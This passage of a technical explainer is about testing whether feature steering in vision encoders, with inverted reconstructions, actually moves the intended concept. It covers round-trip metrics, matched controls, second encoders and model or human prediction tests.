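This limitation also applies to MCD's subspaces. Suppose the concept part of a vector is (3, 1), where the first number relates to the colour of a head and the second to its angle. Multiplying this part by different strengths can give (1.5, 0.5) or (6, 2), but never (1, 3). Colour and angle always change in the same proportion, so the series can't show their separate effects.

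A grid of images can vary two directions independently. Fel and colleagues made such grids with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. In one, the angle of a hat's brim, the shape of its crown and its orientation change smoothly from tile to tile. They steered the image generator itself, so they didn't need an inverter. A classifier would need one, but FeatInv would take about two minutes to produce a 5 × 5 grid.

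### Comparing the same feature across images

A change in one photograph may depend on what else is in it, so the next step is to steer the same feature in other photographs. Gu and colleagues show three images for each of two features. Strengthening a patch feature of SigLIP 2 generally added more green herbs, and strengthening a [CLS] feature of DINOv3 made car headlights taller and brighter. In further examples with birds, steering one [CLS] feature lightened the selected patches, and steering another made a white strip on a duck's face more prominent.

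Agreement across images is more informative for the [CLS] features. Editing a patch feature adds a multiple of the same direction w_k in every image, which partly explains why the results are similar. For a [CLS] feature, the method calculates a new combination of patch features for each image. If these different combinations all make headlights taller, the change more likely reflects the target feature than one particular edit.

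The same γ can also produce edits of different sizes in different images. With γ = 2, a patch where the feature's activation is 5 receives an edit of 5w_k, while a patch where it is 50 receives an edit of 50w_k. A weak effect in one image may therefore just reflect a small edit. The relative strength s used for [CLS] features avoids much of this problem.

Parekh and colleagues measured consistency across images instead of judging it by eye. For each concept, they took images in which it was strongly active and generated two versions of each, one with the concept's activation set to twice its highest value among those images and one with it set to zero. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart and tested it on new images. Its average accuracy over all concepts was 85 percent for birds and 82.7 percent for cars, where guessing would give 50 percent. An earlier method,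 FLINT, reached 72.6 and 70 percent.

A high consistency score means that the changes have something in common, but they may still involve more than one property. In their face images, Parekh and colleagues found a concept that increased both squinting and beards, which would score well if it did so in every image. Similarly, the headlight feature could represent height, brightness or a type of headlight that has both. Steering it on cars with tall, dim headlights and on cars with low, bright ones would help to separate these possibilities.

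## Testing whether the intended concept moved

A bird's tail can look whiter in the steered reconstruction even though the encoder's "white tail" feature is no more active on that picture than before. Gu and colleagues check for this by feeding their reconstructions back into the encoder and measuring the feature again.

### The round-trip test, step by step

For one photograph x and one SAE feature k, the test has four steps.

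1. Compute φ = f(x) and invert it without an edit, which gives D(φ).
2. Steer feature k, which gives φ′, and invert that to get D(φ′).
3. Run both reconstructions through the encoder and the SAE. Write z_k(·) for the feature's activation on an image.
4. Subtract the activation on the unedited reconstruction from the activation on the steered one:

Δz_k = z_k(D(φ′)) − z_k(D(φ)).

The edited reconstruction should be compared with the unedited one because reconstruction alone can change a feature's activation. As an invented example, suppose "white tail" has an activation of 12 on the photograph, 9 on the unedited reconstruction and 11 on a reconstruction with the feature doubled. The edit worked, because the activation rose by 11 − 9 = 2. Comparing with the photograph would give 11 − 12 = −1, as if steering had weakened the concept. Gu and colleagues also report the change divided by the feature's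 activation on the photograph. In this example, that ratio is 2/12, or about 0.17.

The same test can be run on FeatInv's reconstructions, with the same seed for both images and several seeds per photograph. The average length of φ_c over all positions could serve as the measure, since an MCD concept has no single activation. If an edit shrinks φ_c to a quarter, a perfect inverter would produce an image in which this average is also a quarter of its baseline.

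The May 2025 FeatInv manuscript reports no test of whether steering moved the intended concept. In the closest experiment, Neukirch and colleagues blended the feature maps of two photographs, inverted each blend and compared the reconstruction's feature map with the blended one. The similarity was highest for the unblended maps and typically lowest when both photographs had equal weight. An inverter may therefore be less accurate on edited activations than on those from real photographs.

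### Four measures of control

Gu and colleagues repeat the test at several strengths and summarise the results with four measures. Here s is the signed steering strength. For patch features, γ − 1 can replace s, since γ = 1 means no edit.

Direction correctness is the share of edits that move the feature the intended way. Over N edits with nonzero strength, it is

(1/N) Σᵢ 1[sᵢ Δz_k(sᵢ) > 0],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

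Monotonicity looks at a whole series of strengths for one feature and one photograph. The series passes if each step up in strength raises the response:

Δz_k(sᵢ₊₁) − Δz_k(sᵢ) > 10⁻⁶ for every i.

The score is the share of series that pass.

Strength correlation is more forgiving. It ranks the strengths and the responses and computes Spearman's correlation between the ranks. Without ties, this is

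ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks and n is the number of strengths. Gu and colleagues average ρ over all series.

Suppose that at γ = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 the responses are −5, −2, 0, +2 and +1. All four edits move the response in the right direction. The response falls at the last step, so the series isn't monotonic. That drop swaps two ranks, giving Σdᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9.

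Selectivity compares the target with the other features:

|Δz_k| / (average of |Δz_j| over all j ≠ k).

A selectivity of 1 means that steering changed the target only as much as the average other feature. Selectivity can be far above 1 even when side effects are large, because an SAE leaves most features at zero. The [CLS] dictionary has 4,096 features. If the target and 40 others each change by 2 and the rest stay at zero, the average other feature changes by only 0.02, and selectivity is about 102. Gu and colleagues record feature values before and after the SAE sets most of them to zero, but they don't specify which values they use in their definition of selectivity. A list of the features that changed most would remove this uncertainty and show what else the edit affected.

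### What 64.4 percent means

Gu and colleagues report these results for single patch features and for [CLS] features:

| Steered feature | Direction correctness | Monotonicity | Strength correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
| [CLS] | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

If every edit moved the feature either up or down at random, direction correctness would be 50 percent. The patch result is only 14.4 points better. One way to interpret it is to suppose that steering controlled the feature in a share p of cases and had a random effect in the rest. Then

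p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.644,

which gives p = 0.288. On this model, steering controlled the feature in only 29 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for [CLS] features.

However, the coin-toss comparison probably makes the patch edits look too erratic. An edit that leaves the feature unchanged also counts as a failure, and the scores suggest that this happened often. The response is zero at γ = 1, so if it rises strictly through all five settings of γ, all four edits have the right direction. If 63.1 percent of series did this, they would account for 63.1 of the 64.4 percentage points, and only 3.5 percent of edits in the other series would have the right direction. Systematic reversal could explain this, but it would also pull the average correlation far below 0.71.

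Flat responses fit the results better than reversed ones. Gu and colleagues also describe a passing series as "nondecreasing", and under that looser definition a flat series would pass the monotonicity test but fail on direction. This reasoning assumes that each series includes all five settings and counts equally. If that is right, many of the failures are edits that disappeared somewhere between the activations and the re-encoded picture, and fewer are edits that moved the concept backwards.

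The monotonicity score is much further above chance, because five values in random order rise steadily only once in 120 times. Steering a patch feature therefore seems to work at every strength in some cases and hardly at all in others. Anyone who wants to interpret a particular feature has to run the test on that feature, because the average is of little use for this.

The higher [CLS] scores don't show that [CLS] features are easier to control in general. Gu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the complementary signals from many patch features. But each [CLS] edit is also designed to raise the target and has a fixed relative length, whereas a patch edit may be tiny. The detailed [CLS] evaluation also covers only 128 features from one encoder, DINOv3, with five bird photographs per feature, all from one collection.

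### Following a change through the pipeline

Gu and colleagues also measured [CLS] edits at several points as they were converted into an image and back into activations. They compared their combinations of K patch features with dense-gradient steering, which moves the same patches directly along the target's gradient.

| Strength and method | Edit entering the last block | Edit leaving the last block | Target change inside the network | Target change after the round trip | Mean squared image change |
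|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, dense | 140.8 | 4,163.9 | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 0.01, K = 256 | 140.8 | 441.5 | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.000039 |
| 0.03, dense | 422.4 | 16,024.6 | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 0.03, K = 256 | 422.4 | 1,575.9 | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.00033 |

At a strength of 0.03, the dense edit and the edit with combined patch features both enter the last block with a length of 422.4. The block amplifies the dense edit 38-fold and the combined edit less than fourfold. Inside the network, the dense edit raises the target by 342.5 and the combined edit by 99.8. After the decoder produces a picture and the encoder processes it, the target is 18.5 lower than on the unedited reconstruction with the dense edit, but still 33.9 higher with the combined edit. The picture from the dense edit is badly degraded and no longer shows the concept.

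Dense steering works at low strength. At 0.01, it raises the target by 28.7 after the round trip, more than twice as much as the combined edit does. The fairest comparison is therefore between dense steering at 0.01 and K = 256 at 0.03, because their final responses are similar (28.7 and 33.9). The dense edit's mean squared image change is about 14 times as large. This supports the claim that the combined edit is cleaner, without relying on a strength at which dense steering fails.

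Even the combined edit loses about two thirds of its effect, dropping from 99.8 to 33.9, when the edited activations are decoded into an image and the image is encoded again. Inside the network, the [CLS] token receives information directly from the edited patches, whereas here the effect has to pass through the image and then every layer of the encoder. The decoder may have failed to draw part of the change, or there may be no image that would produce all of it. These measurements don't separate the two explanations.

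Adding patch features increased the round-trip response, but going beyond 128 added little. At 0.03, the response was 13.7 with 8 features, 31.9 with 128 and 33.9 with 256.

### Side effects and the contrastive mean

At strengths that gave roughly equal target responses, the combined edit was more selective than dense steering once it included more than 32 patch features. With only a few, the "object is elsewhere" feature made up a large share of the edit and made it less selective. Choosing patch features by sensitivity alone, whether or not they were active in the photograph, gave a slightly larger response when K was small. But the response levelled off at a lower strength, and selectivity fell further behind as K increased.

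The contrastive mean, Gu and colleagues' difference-of-means baseline, had almost no effect on the target, either inside the network or after the round trip. Its selectivity stayed close to 1. This is surprising because differences of means steered colour well in vision-language models.

One possible reason is that an average direction is the same for every photograph, whereas the gradient and the combined edit are specific to each one. For a concept that appears in different places and poses, much of the difference may average out. The result is a reason to test a difference of means before trusting it, but it only covers [CLS] features steered through patches. A direction from carefully matched pictures of white and dark tails could also do better.

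### Controls of the same size

A target that rises after steering is weak evidence if almost any edit would raise it. Gu and colleagues' check of their patch-feature ranking is a control of this kind, but its edits differed in size:

| Patch features steered | Average absolute change in the [CLS] feature | Average size of the edit | Change relative to edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 7.70 | 396.4 | 1.94% |
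| Random active | 0.23 | 92.8 | 0.20% |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.01 | 35.3 | 0.02% |

The random edits were less than a quarter as large as the top-ranked ones, and the bottom-ranked edits were less than a tenth as large. Dividing by the size corrects for this only if the response grows in proportion to the edit. This doesn't hold for dense steering, where tripling the strength changed the response from +28.7 to −18.5. The control also uses absolute changes, so it shows that the ranking finds influential features, but not that they move the target in the intended direction.

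A better control gives every comparison direction the same length as the real edit. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does this for language models, with vectors that make a model carry out a particular task. In Llama, the effect looked specific, since the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.824 and four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the effect wasn't specific, since three structured comparison directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665, above the right vector's 0.544. A random direction scored only 0.175, so comparing the right vector with that direction alone would have made the effect look specific.

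For "white tail", the control set should therefore include directions for other real features, such as "grey back" or "spread wings", scaled to the same length and applied to the same patches. A test using only random directions would have missed the problem in Qwen.

### When one encoder is on both sides

The round-trip test uses the same encoder f to produce the activations that the inverter learns to turn into pictures and to measure the result. So a picture could raise the target through a faint pattern that affects f but no person would recognise as a white tail.

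*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) documents an extreme case. CycleGAN translates pictures from one style to another and back, and its training penalises differences between the original and the restored picture. The system learned to hide information about the original in a nearly invisible signal in the translated picture, so it could restore the original accurately without the visible content carrying that information.

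FeatInv and the RAE decoder should be less likely to produce such a signal than pixel searches and guided diffusion, because their training doesn't directly reward a match after re-encoding. Still, with any inverter, a small image change could be such a signal. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the combined edit at 0.03 changed pixels by an average of only about 1.8 percent of the brightness range. If the same total change were concentrated in 5 percent of the pixels, each would change by about 8 percent, which a viewer might well see. The average doesn't show whether the change was spread out or concentrated.

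Research on counterfactual images, which are pictures changed just enough to alter a classifier's decision, faces the same difficulty. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found that several common measures give good scores to tiny changes resembling adversarial attacks. They proposed an "oracle score", the share of changed images that a second classifier assigns to the same class as the first. They expected this to help because tiny adversarial changes tend to work only on the model they were made for, but they warned that an attack on one classifier may also fool the other.

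### A second encoder

To check the concept with a second encoder, a researcher can fit a probe in that encoder, using photographs with and without white tails, and compare the probe's output on D(φ′) and D(φ). The probe is used because feature k of one SAE does not correspond to feature k in another network. The labels should come from people where possible, because labels based on high and low activations of feature k would also train the probe to detect whatever else the feature responds to.

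Different ways of measuring a concept can disagree, even within one network. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) mapped a vision model's activations into CLIP's activation space, erased the concept "wheels" there and mapped the result back. They had separately trained a linear model to detect wheels, and its score fell only from 0.92 to 0.79 after the edit. Erasing "ears", which weren't in the pictures, also lowered the wheels score, to 0.84. The wheels erasure would have looked far more complete if they had relied only on the measure that defined the edit.

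A second model is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first if it has a different architecture and different training data. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses a second model with the same architecture as the first, and *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a committee of alternative classifiers trained on the same data.

A second encoder also doesn't guarantee a natural picture. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares face-editing methods using a measure designed to expose adversarial changes. The measure correctly gave low scores to two methods that changed the classifier's decision mostly through faint alterations. But another method scored well even though it often added masks and textures that didn't look like parts of a face, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

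Several probes in the second encoder can also show which other attributes changed as side effects. Hvilshøj and colleagues' Label Variation Score uses a separate classifier for each labelled attribute and measures how much its predictions change between the two images. Adding makeup to a face should not change the prediction for "smiling", though it may reasonably change the one for "wearing lipstick". For birds, probes for back colour, wing position and background could show whether those attributes changed along with a whiter tail. This method cannot detect changes in unlabelled attributes.

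### An independently trained inverter

The other remedy is to keep the edited activations and change the inverter. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) does this for face recognition. A face-recognition model turns a photograph into a template, a vector of 512 numbers that software can compare with stored templates. *SCOUT* adds an SAE feature's direction to the template, rescales the result to length 1 and turns it back into a face.

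For one of their face encoders, they had two inverters. One was a decoder trained by regression, and the other was Arc2Face, a diffusion model that other researchers had trained independently. They used both to decode the same edited templates for the concepts "smiling", "overweight", "gray beard" and "sunglasses". With CLIP, they scored how well each image fit a text description, then subtracted the score of the unedited reconstruction. They used different descriptions to find a feature and to test it, so a feature couldn't pass just by matching the wording used to select it.

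Both inverters moved all four concepts in the intended direction on average over 100 templates, but the size of the change differed between them. In one example, the same edited template raised the score for "smiling" by 0.32 with one inverter and by 0.94 with the other. The direction of the change is therefore better evidence than its size, which partly depends on the inverter.

SCOUT doesn't feed the reconstructed faces back into the face-recognition model. It shows that an outside model recognises the concept in the picture, but not that the original encoder does. A round trip through the original encoder supplies the missing half, and the two results together are easier to interpret than either alone:

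| Original encoder's target rises | Independent model detects more of the concept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The picture contains the concept in a form that both models recognise |
| Yes | No | The change is too faint or specific to one encoder, or the concept has the wrong name |
| No | Yes | The inverter added the concept, or the feature represents something else |
| No | No | The edit was too small or got lost on the way |

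### Comparing the head with the whole classifier

The class scores allow a further check. This one follows from the set-up and isn't a published result. The head g can compute scores directly from the steered activations, without any picture, and the whole classifier can compute them from the steered reconstruction. For a class y, the two changes are

Δ_head = g_y(φ′) − g_y(φ)

and

Δ_image = g_y(f(D(φ′))) − g_y(f(D(φ))).

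If the picture shows what the head responded to, the two changes should have the same sign and a similar size. Suppose that weakening a concept lowers the "indigo bunting" score by 3.0 in the head but by only 0.4 through the picture. The picture is then missing most of the effect on the score, so a viewer shouldn't use it to explain the score. If the score instead falls by 6.0 through the picture, the inverter has probably changed other relevant details along with the concept.

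Neukirch and colleagues' comparisons of predicted classes cover only unedited feature maps, so they don't show whether the two changes agree.

Scores are more informative here than the predicted class, because a score can change a lot without changing the decision. In the 2026 comparison of face-editing methods, one method almost always changed hair colour or sex as intended. But when a classifier relied on both attributes, changing one of them changed its decision only about half the time, because the other still favoured the original class.

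This check uses the same classifier on both sides, so it has the same weakness as the round trip.

### A checklist

1. Choose the feature, the photographs and the strengths before looking at any steered pictures. Include edits in both directions.
2. Run the pipeline with γ = 1 or s = 0. It should return the unedited reconstruction exactly, and with a diffusion inverter this also checks that the seed is fixed.
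3. Re-encode the unedited reconstruction. If the target feature has vanished, try another photograph or inverter, since a feature at zero leaves no room to measure weakening.
4. Measure the target inside the network after steering. If it moves the wrong way there, check the sign of the direction before blaming the inverter.
5. Re-encode the steered reconstructions and plot Δz_k against the strength, for each photograph separately. Discard strengths beyond the point where the response turns back.
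6. Report direction correctness, monotonicity and strength correlation for this feature, and count unchanged responses separately from reversed ones.
7. Compute selectivity and list the other features that changed most.
8. Repeat the test with random directions and with the directions of other real features, at the same edit length and on the same patches.
9. Measure the concept in a second encoder and, if one is available, repeat the inversion with an independently trained inverter.
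10. If the encoder has a head, compare Δ_head with Δ_image before using the picture to explain a class score.

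## Testing whether the images help someone identify the concept

A steered reconstruction can pass the round-trip test and still mislead the viewer about the concept. Gu and colleagues therefore test explanations by prediction. Someone who understands what a feature represents should be able to tell which of two new photographs activates it more.

### A prediction test with matched photographs

The test covers two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of car photographs (Cars), and ImageNet, each with both DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Gu and colleagues first removed features that are never active, are active too often, or respond too much to the background. For each of the eight combinations of dataset and model, they then drew 1,000 of the remaining patch features at random and selected five pairs of photographs per feature, or 5,000 pairs per combination.

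The encoder's activations for the two photographs in a pair must be more similar than those for 99 percent of random pairs. This prevents the judge from succeeding by noticing that one picture shows a duck and the other a sparrow. The target feature's activation must also be above the 85th percentile on one photograph and less than 15 percent as high on the other.

The judge is GPT-5.6-Terra, a vision-language model from OpenAI. It receives an explanation of the feature and the two photographs, and answers A or B, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The simplest explanation is a sentence the same model wrote from the top examples, which are photographs that activate the feature strongly. The other explanations are made of images, combining top examples, low-activation examples, and pairs of reconstructions, one with the feature weakened and one with it strengthened. A heatmap on the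 top examples marks where the feature is active.

| Dataset and encoder | Text | Top | Top + reconstructions | Top + low | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
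| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

On NABirds with DINOv3, adding reconstructions to the top examples raises accuracy by 1.9 points, while adding low-activation photographs raises it by 6.7. Low-activation photographs help more in all eight combinations, with an average gain of 5.0 points compared with 0.8 for reconstructions. They also don't need an inverter, so they are the first thing to add to a set of top examples.

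Reconstructions still help a little when the judge already has both kinds of photograph. Accuracy rises in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain, on NABirds with DINOv3, is 90 more correct answers out of 5,000, and the judge still gets 1,260 wrong.

The size of this last gain is somewhat uncertain. According to the general description of the experiment, heatmaps accompany the top examples throughout, but the judge's instructions mention a heatmap when all three kinds of evidence are present and not when the judge sees only top and low-activation photographs. If the instructions list everything the judge saw, the heatmaps may account for some of the gain. The comparison between top examples with and without reconstructions doesn't have this problem.

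### Succeeding by elimination

The format of the test may favour low-activation examples, because they show the judge what one of the two photographs should resemble. An earlier version of the two-photograph task showed people strongly and weakly activating images for a unit of a network. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, apparently because they could work out what the unit did not respond to and rule out a photograph.

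Gu and colleagues' pairs are harder to solve by elimination because the photographs are so similar, but 50 percent may not be the right baseline for every column of the table. Giving the judge only low-activation examples would measure how often it can answer correctly by elimination. For the reconstructions, a suitable control would be a pair made by steering a different feature. If those images helped as much, the judge would be benefiting from something other than the target concept.

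### Why reconstructions lowered accuracy on ImageNet

On ImageNet with DINOv3, adding reconstructions to the top examples lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 percent, or 165 fewer correct answers. When low-activation examples were also included, adding the reconstructions lowered accuracy only from 76.9 to 76.2 percent.

Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the more active photograph easier to identify. The text scores support this, since on ImageNet a single sentence works almost as well as the photographs it describes. An easy test explains why the reconstructions add little, but it doesn't explain why they make the results worse. The judge may have relied on misleading reconstructions, especially since it was instructed to look for a property that both the heatmap and the reconstructions support.

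The SAE is another possible cause, since less accurate feature directions could produce less useful edits. For DINOv3, its mean squared error was 114.6 on ImageNet and between 62 and 76 on the other three datasets, a difference Gu and colleagues attribute to less thorough training. Checking whether the identification errors are concentrated in features that fail the round-trip test would help to show whether the edit was bad or a good edit was misread.

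### How the tail-feather reconstruction narrows the answer

A reconstruction can help a judge choose between two photographs. For example, the photographs for the pale tail feather feature left open whether it represents colour or pose. Suppose photograph A shows a flying bird with a dark, spread tail, and photograph B shows a perched bird with a white, folded one. A judge who thinks the feature represents a spread tail will choose A, while one who thinks it represents whiteness will choose B. Strengthening the feature whitened the tail in Gu and colleagues' reconstructions, so a judge who sees them should choose B.

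However, the method may show a change of colour better than a change of pose. The decoder can whiten a tail by altering only the patches that already contain it, but to spread the tail it would also have to turn neighbouring patches of sky into feathers, and the edit leaves most of those patches unchanged. A tail that stays folded is therefore only weak evidence against the pose explanation.

Photographs that differ in a single attribute would provide a better test. In Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, an image editor changes one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and keeps its identity, pose and background. The researchers check the results with an attribute predictor and remove failures by hand. They also find, from human annotations, which SAE features go with each attribute.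 If the SAE has learned the attributes, the edit should switch on the features for "spotted" and switch off those for "solid". Their score is

Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add and Δ_rem are the average changes, between −1 and 1, in whether any matching feature is active. The score fell almost to zero for an SAE with untrained, random weights, whereas a common measure of how consistent a feature's images are barely distinguished trained from untrained SAEs.

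For the tail feature, the researcher would need one set of pairs that differ only in tail colour and another that differ only in pose. If the feature responds to the first set and not to the second, whiteness is the better name. As in the check with untrained weights, the researcher could also run the prediction test on features from an untrained SAE. If the judge still does well, its success partly reflects general similarity between photographs.

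### What gets lost in a sentence

The judge might succeed by matching the test photographs to the examples without identifying the concept. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues had the model describe each set of images in one sentence and gave the judge only that sentence. They used 200 features from NABirds with DINOv3, which gave 1,000 pairs.

| Images behind the explanation | Judge reads a sentence | Judge sees the images |
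|---|---|---|
| Top | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top + reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top + low | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Once the model had both kinds of photograph, the reconstructions added 3.5 points for the judge that saw the images and nothing for the judge that read the sentence. Gu and colleagues think a short sentence can't hold all the information, which is plausible because the model could write only one. But the result also fits the suspicion that the judge uses reconstructions for visual matching. Letting the model write a full paragraph would help separate these explanations. If the benefit returned, the length limit was probably the cause.

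Small differences in this table may be due to chance, since each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.5 points even if all answers are independent. The choice of features matters more. In another experiment with 200 features from the same dataset and encoder, top examples alone reached 70.6 percent instead of 63.4, so scores should only be compared within one experiment. In that other experiment, heatmaps also worked better than coloured outlines around the active patches, with 70.6 against 67.0 percent for top examples alone and 72.1 against 70.5 percent with reconstructions added.

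### Why CLIP and overlap scores miss the difference

Two automatic scores are common for descriptions of features. The CLIP score measures how similar a description is to the active image regions, according to a model trained on captioned images. The overlap score, IoU, has another model mark the region that fits the description and compares it with the region where the feature is active:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

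Gu and colleagues computed the CLIP score and IoU for sentences based on the four sets of images. The CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 and the IoU between 0.232 and 0.248, and neither improved consistently as they added evidence. They contrast this with the large differences in their main results. That comparison is a little unfair, since the main results mostly come from a judge that is given images, while CLIP and IoU are used to score sentences. In the sentence column above, accuracy varies by only 4.4 points. Even so, prediction accuracy favours the sentences based on low-activation examples, and neither CLIP nor IoU does.

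The scores are weak for fine-grained features. "A bird's white tail" and "a bird's spread tail" can refer to the same pixels, so IoU can't distinguish them. CLIP could in principle, but Gu and colleagues suspect that it hasn't learned to recognise such details reliably.

As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered a vision encoder along random directions and had a language model describe the result. The mean CLIP score was only slightly lower than for real features (0.179 versus 0.186), but the chance that an image generated from the description activated the feature more than a random photograph did fell from 0.691 to 0.439. Because the CLIP score barely distinguishes real features from random directions, it is a poor way to compare good explanations.

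### Describing the steered activations in words

Ferrando and colleagues' main method steers a feature on a blank image and has a language model describe the feature, so it needs no inverter. It takes one pass per feature and no collection of photographs, apart from choosing the steering strength on 500 validation features.

In the combined method, the researchers give the language model the top five photographs while steering the feature in each one. With another encoder, InternVL3, images generated from the descriptions beat random photographs 65.5 percent of the time when the descriptions came from blank-image steering, 76.8 to 77.5 percent when they came from photographs alone, and 82.3 to 83.3 percent when they came from the combined method. These figures aren't comparable with Gu and colleagues' accuracies, because a random photograph is much easier to beat than a closely matched one.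 But in both studies, steering is more useful when added to photographs than when it replaces them.

Steering seems most useful for background features, which Gu and colleagues largely excluded from their test. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features on which the IoU scores of steering and photographs differed most. For InternVL3, steering gave a background description for 125 features that the language model described as animals after seeing photographs with heatmaps. Covering everything outside the active regions of the photographs reduced these errors to 19, while adding steering to the heatmaps reduced them only to 117. Because the 300 features were chosen for their large differences in score, the counts don't show how common the problem is.

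The blank image needs an unsteered baseline, just as a steered reconstruction does. Without steering, the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version described a stylised bird in flight. Someone who saw only its description after steering might have attributed the bird to the feature. Recording the unsteered description as well guards against this mistake without giving up the larger models, which gave better descriptions on average.

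Reconstruction is still the more direct option for a classifier with no language model attached. It also shows the change in the context of a particular bird and lets viewers describe it in their own words. The blank-image method can cover thousands of features quickly, and Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions from photographs tend to be better when the steering description agrees with them. A researcher could therefore use the blank-image method to find features whose descriptions disagree, and reconstruct images only for those.

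### What practitioners did with steering

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers and had them try steering. The participants used a web tool to investigate mistakes by CLIP. In one task, text written on an image caused the wrong classification. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. Participants first saw a ranking of the SAE features that contributed to the prediction, with example images. They then got sliders to scale each feature's activation from zero to double.

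All eight participants corrected both mistakes, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. Seven suppressed features they suspected of causing the mistakes, and only two tried strengthening the desired ones. Labarta and colleagues note that the tool may have encouraged suppression by listing the features that contributed most to the wrong answer. Before steering, the two participants who expressed strong trust based it on how plausible the explanations seemed. After steering, six participants based their trust on how the model had responded.

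Participants didn't always need to understand a mistake to correct it. One fixed the first error on the fourth attempt without recognising that the text was the problem or identifying the feature responsible. Only one of the eight participants understood how the slider changed the activation. A study of steered reconstructions should therefore ask people to name the concept or predict new cases, not just produce a desired output.

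The participants saw changed predictions, not reconstructed images, so the interviews can't show whether reconstructions help. The tasks were also easy, since the causes were visible in the photographs, and they always came in the same order. Still, the interviews suggest practitioners want pictures, since seven participants valued the example images and four found the text descriptions confusing.

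### Model judges and human judges

Gu and colleagues' test had no human participants. GPT-5.6-Terra's success shows that the images contain information a capable model can use, but people may overlook a faint change or notice one that the model does not use.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared model and human judges on a related task. They divided photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model write a caption for each square. A language model, Gemma, used the captions and activations to work out what a feature represented, then predicted its activation on other images. People did the same using the images instead of captions. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

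| Feature | Gemma | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| "Water" | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Gemma did better than people on both features, so a model's score can overstate how well people would do. Gemma and people tended to succeed on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62 over 14 images. But the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87, and two features are too few to show whether a model would rank different explanations as people would. Chiaburu and colleagues also shuffled the captions as a control, which reduced the model's average score on a larger set of features from 0.35 to about zero. Shuffling reconstructions between features would be an equally simple check on GPT-5.6-Terra.

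Nobody seems to have published a study of whether steered reconstructions from a vision encoder help people identify a concept. The closest human evidence concerns synthetic images optimised to activate one part of a network as strongly as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants had a task similar to GPT-5.6-Terra's: they chose which of two photographs strongly activated a feature map. Natural example images helped them more than synthetic ones.

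Zimmermann and Borowski (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people which of two patches in a photograph changed a unit's activation more when covered. People were right 68 percent of the time with synthetic images and 60 percent with no explanation, but simpler alternatives worked about as well as the synthetic images.

These findings are a reason for caution, but they may not apply to steered reconstructions. A reconstruction starts from a real photograph and is shown beside an unedited version, whereas a synthetic image has no starting scene and may not look like anything in particular. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) suggests that synthetic images may help less because the network it examined processes them very differently from natural images until its last layers. A reconstruction that stays close to a photograph might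 avoid this problem.

A human study could reuse Gu and colleagues' matched pairs. One group would see top- and low-activation photographs, another would also see steered reconstructions of the target feature, and a third would see reconstructions of a different feature. Detecting a rise from 73.0 to 74.8 percent with 80 percent probability would take roughly 9,300 independent answers per group. That is a lot, but Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people in their study of SAE features. A smaller study could focus on features whose photographs fit two specific interpretations, such as a white tail or a spread tail, because reconstructions should help most there.

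Asking people whether the images seem helpful would not be enough. Colin and colleagues' participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six models tested when people had to point to where a feature would be active in a new photograph.

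## When the image misleads

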